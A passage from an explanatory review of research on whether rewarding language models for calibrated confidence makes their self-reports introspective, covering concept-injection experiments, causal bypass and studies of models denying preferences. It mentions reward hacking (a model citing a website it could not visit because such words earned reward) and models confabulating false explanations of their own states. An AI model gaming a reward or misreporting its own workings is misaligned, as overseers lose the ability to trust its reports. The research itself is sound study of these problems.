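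A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes the method's ordinary language about uncertainty. It takes the trained model's response and confidence numbers, and adds phrases that human raters associate with similar levels of confidence. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier method in at least 95% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Because the reinforcement learning changed the trained model's numbers and a different model wrote the phrases, this doesn't show that the trained model would describe its own limits more accurately if someone asked it in conversation.

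### What counts as introspection

A model's description of its own state can be accurate without depending on that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets four criteria for introspection. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the state were different.
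- **Internality:** the state affects the description from inside the model, and not only through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

To illustrate the last criterion, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because it is inclined to say that word. Its answer would be true, but the model needn't have recognised anything about its state before writing "love".

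An accurate confidence report often wouldn't count as introspection by these criteria. A model trained with RLCR bases its stated confidence partly on text it has just written, so its report can fail the internality criterion.

A model can also report on its knowledge without inspecting its own activity. Lindsey describes an earlier study of how a model distinguishes the people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The mechanism that recognises a name appeared to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. The model may therefore be able to report whether it knows about someone without checking which facts it can retrieve.

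A reward for abstaining could strengthen a mechanism like this and improve the model's behaviour. The model would correctly decline questions about unfamiliar people, and its "I don't know" would usually be true. But it might still answer confidently when asked for a fact it never learned about a famous person. A model could therefore get better at abstaining by learning to recognise which names are familiar, without learning to check whether it has found an answer.

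### Detecting a concept placed inside the model

Lindsey tested whether a model's self-descriptions depend on its internal states by changing those states directly, using a method called concept injection. To find a direction that represents a concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this direction to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

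A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the most effective settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Injection also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the concept.

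Another experiment tested statements about intention. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. It also made up reasons for having thought of the word, so a self-report that depends partly on an internal state can still include a false explanation.

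Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass Lindsey's injection test by detecting that something is odd, since the only unusual trials are the ones with an injection. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could distinguish injections from normal trials, as some Claude models could, but they often classed the obsession prompts as injections too. When the researchers added a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The Claude model might do better, but the researchers couldn't run the test on it because outsiders have no access to its activations.

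They also describe an objection by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the injected concept. Opus 4.1 did have to name the concept to succeed, but Lindsey considers the naming the less surprising part, because an injected concept tends to make a model talk about it anyway.

Singh and colleagues wouldn't consider even reliable detection enough. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, without representing anything about the model's thoughts. This rule would register the model's current state and use it in a report, so it would meet the looser definition of self-monitoring given earlier. But the self-monitoring would be very narrow, and it wouldn't be a reason to trust other statements the model makes about itself.

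### Which training produces these reports

Lindsey also tested base models, which have completed only pretraining. They often reported injected thoughts that weren't there, and none detected real injections at a higher rate than it raised false alarms. Lindsey concludes that later training is important for bringing out the ability. Some variants of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests detected more injections than the standard versions, while others often raised false alarms. Each variant has the same pretrained base as its standard version, so differences between the two come from later training, whereas differences between one Claude model and another could also come from pretraining.

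Geiping says that Macar and colleagues found that models may learn to detect injections through DPO on unrelated data. DPO, the preference training that Gul and colleagues used for comparison, doesn't in itself score self-assessment. So if a model trained to state its confidence could also detect injections, researchers shouldn't credit the confidence reward without a comparison model.

Training a behaviour can also change how a model describes itself. Lindsey recounts experiments in which models that had learned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. This is some of the best evidence that self-descriptions can come to follow trained behaviour, and a model rewarded for abstaining might similarly learn to call itself cautious. But that would describe a lasting trait, so even if it were true, it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust the model's next answer.

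Naphade and colleagues produced a narrower effect by training Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its responses to certain questions. Afterwards, the model could name its likely first or second word, although it hadn't been trained to do so. But the researchers had restricted its output to the 50 words used in training, so it may just have produced the word it was already likely to produce, as in Lindsey's example of "love".

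### Training models to report internal states directly

Researchers can also measure some internal states and train models to report them. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report signals such as the activation of a single neuron at a certain word. After ordinary supervised training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in later layers.

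The models had learned to predict the value from other information correlated with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Rewarding accurate confidence could have the same effect, since a model can earn the reward by using cues such as the topic of the question.

Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by also replacing the neuron's values during training and teaching the model to report the replacements. Its reports then followed the neuron much more closely. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, when nobody had changed the value. But the ability didn't extend to layers or neurons absent from training. Although the researchers designed this training to make reports depend on internal states, the model still learned specific connections instead of a general ability to introspect.

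Geiping's own experiment comes closer to testing whether such training changes self-description. It used models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The models learned to answer questions about this routing, such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat", and about the probabilities of possible next words. The correct answers came from the model's own computation during training, so they stayed up to date as the model changed.

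The models learned to answer most of these questions in free conversation, including questions about parts of a conversation they hadn't practised on. But when two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences decided between them, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which had been chosen.

Geiping then gave the trained models broader tests of how they describe themselves. The models claimed human attributes, such as having a body, less often and did slightly better on some questions about hypothetical sentences. Their stated beliefs didn't change significantly in most categories, and their honesty and truthfulness stayed about the same.

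Something other than monitoring could explain these changes. The training consisted of many conversations about layers, experts and probabilities, which may have made the model more likely to describe itself as a computer program, and therefore less likely to write as though it had a body. Training another copy on the same questions with scrambled answers would help separate the two explanations, because that copy would learn the same vocabulary without learning to report its actual states.

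### Why confidence and inner-state vocabulary can stay apart

Language models learn the words they use for doubt, memory and feeling from human text. Later training can adjust a number that a model writes in a particular place, after a particular instruction, without changing what it writes when a user asks how it feels about an answer.

Suppose a model writes 40% in its confidence field and then, when the user asks, replies that it feels quite sure. RLCR scores only the 40%, because the reply isn't part of the training response, so the model earns no extra reward for keeping the two consistent. Where training also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, the penalty discourages changes to much of its wording.

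The network could therefore use the trained estimate when told to state a confidence, but draw on phrases that people often write in such conversations when asked about feelings. The results of Steyvers and colleagues make this plausible, since the skills of stating a numerical confidence and comparing two questions stayed largely separate even though both concerned the model's chance of being right. The effect of Moon's abstention training was narrower still, and disappeared when one line was added to the prompt.

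RLCR also creates some pressure in the other direction, because the model analyses its uncertainty before it writes its confidence as a number. If the number depends on the analysis, phrases that help predict errors will help the model earn reward. A remark such as "the text doesn't give his nationality" can then become more common because it leads to appropriately low confidence. Words in the reasoning may therefore come to depend on the model's uncertainty, even if words in later conversations don't.

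Even here, the reward favours words that lead to the right number, whether or not they are true, as with the model that cited a website it couldn't visit. Training could similarly make "I have an uneasy feeling" a reliable sign that an answer is probably wrong, without testing whether the model felt anything.

### Developers also train how models talk about themselves

If a model started describing its states differently, the cause would be hard to identify, because developers also train models in how to describe their states. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* suggests that this deliberate training is the main reason models ever answer questions about themselves correctly.

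In Lindsey's experiments, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore have learned to decline such questions. Some of the other variants gave false alarms, so there is also a risk that a model that readily plays along will report states it isn't in.

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, independent researcher DeTure (2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experience. DeTure asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then responded to that prompt, described the quality of its thinking and rated it on scales such as "cool" to "warm". In about 4,600 conversations, models denied having preferences in 11% of their first replies, and 18% of their final reflections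 contained a denial.

The rates varied widely. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but made a denial in 85% of its final reflections, and for Kimi-K2.5 the figures were 2.5% and 100%. Most models, 84 of 115, had rates of 25% or less at both points. DeTure attributes the denials to training and treats them as misreports. Differences between developers' training could well explain the variation, but the study didn't change or examine how any model was trained. It also doesn't establish that the denials are false, because choosing a prompt on request is weak evidence of a preference. The final survey mentioned recent research on introspection, which may have encouraged some models to describe experiences.

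Finished commercial models are poor evidence about the effects of rewarding self-assessment. When such a model says that it isn't certain, the wording may come from a reward for accurate confidence, from training to sound modest, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare copies of a model that had the same training in self-description, some with the self-assessment reward and some without.

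### Statements that outcomes can check

The case for transfer is much stronger for statements about knowledge than for statements about feelings. If a model says it probably doesn't know someone's birthday, researchers can ask for the date and check the answer, and over many questions they can measure the model's calibration. A reward based on outcomes can therefore improve such statements, at least on questions like those in training.

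A statement such as "I feel uneasy about this answer" claims both that the answer may well be wrong and that the model feels something. Only the first claim can be checked against outcomes. Suppose two responses give the same answer with 70% confidence, but one adds that the model has a nagging doubt and the other adds that the evidence is mixed. RLCR gives both the same reward, whether or not the model really has a nagging doubt. Training may still make either phrase more common if it happens to appear in successful responses.

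Lindsey makes a similar distinction in the injection experiments. Researchers know whether they injected a concept and which one it was, so they can check those parts of the report. Opus 4.1 sometimes added that the injected thought felt overly intense or stood out unnaturally, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details. DeTure's scales have the same problem, since nobody knows the correct rating for how warm a model's thinking was.

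Geiping's models could learn to report their experts because the program could read the right answer from the computation. There is no agreed way to measure feelings or experience like this, so neither rewarding correct answers nor scoring stated confidence can teach a model to report them accurately. A model trained to predict its own errors very well might also describe its feelings more often or more fluently, but this training would give no reason to think those descriptions were more accurate.
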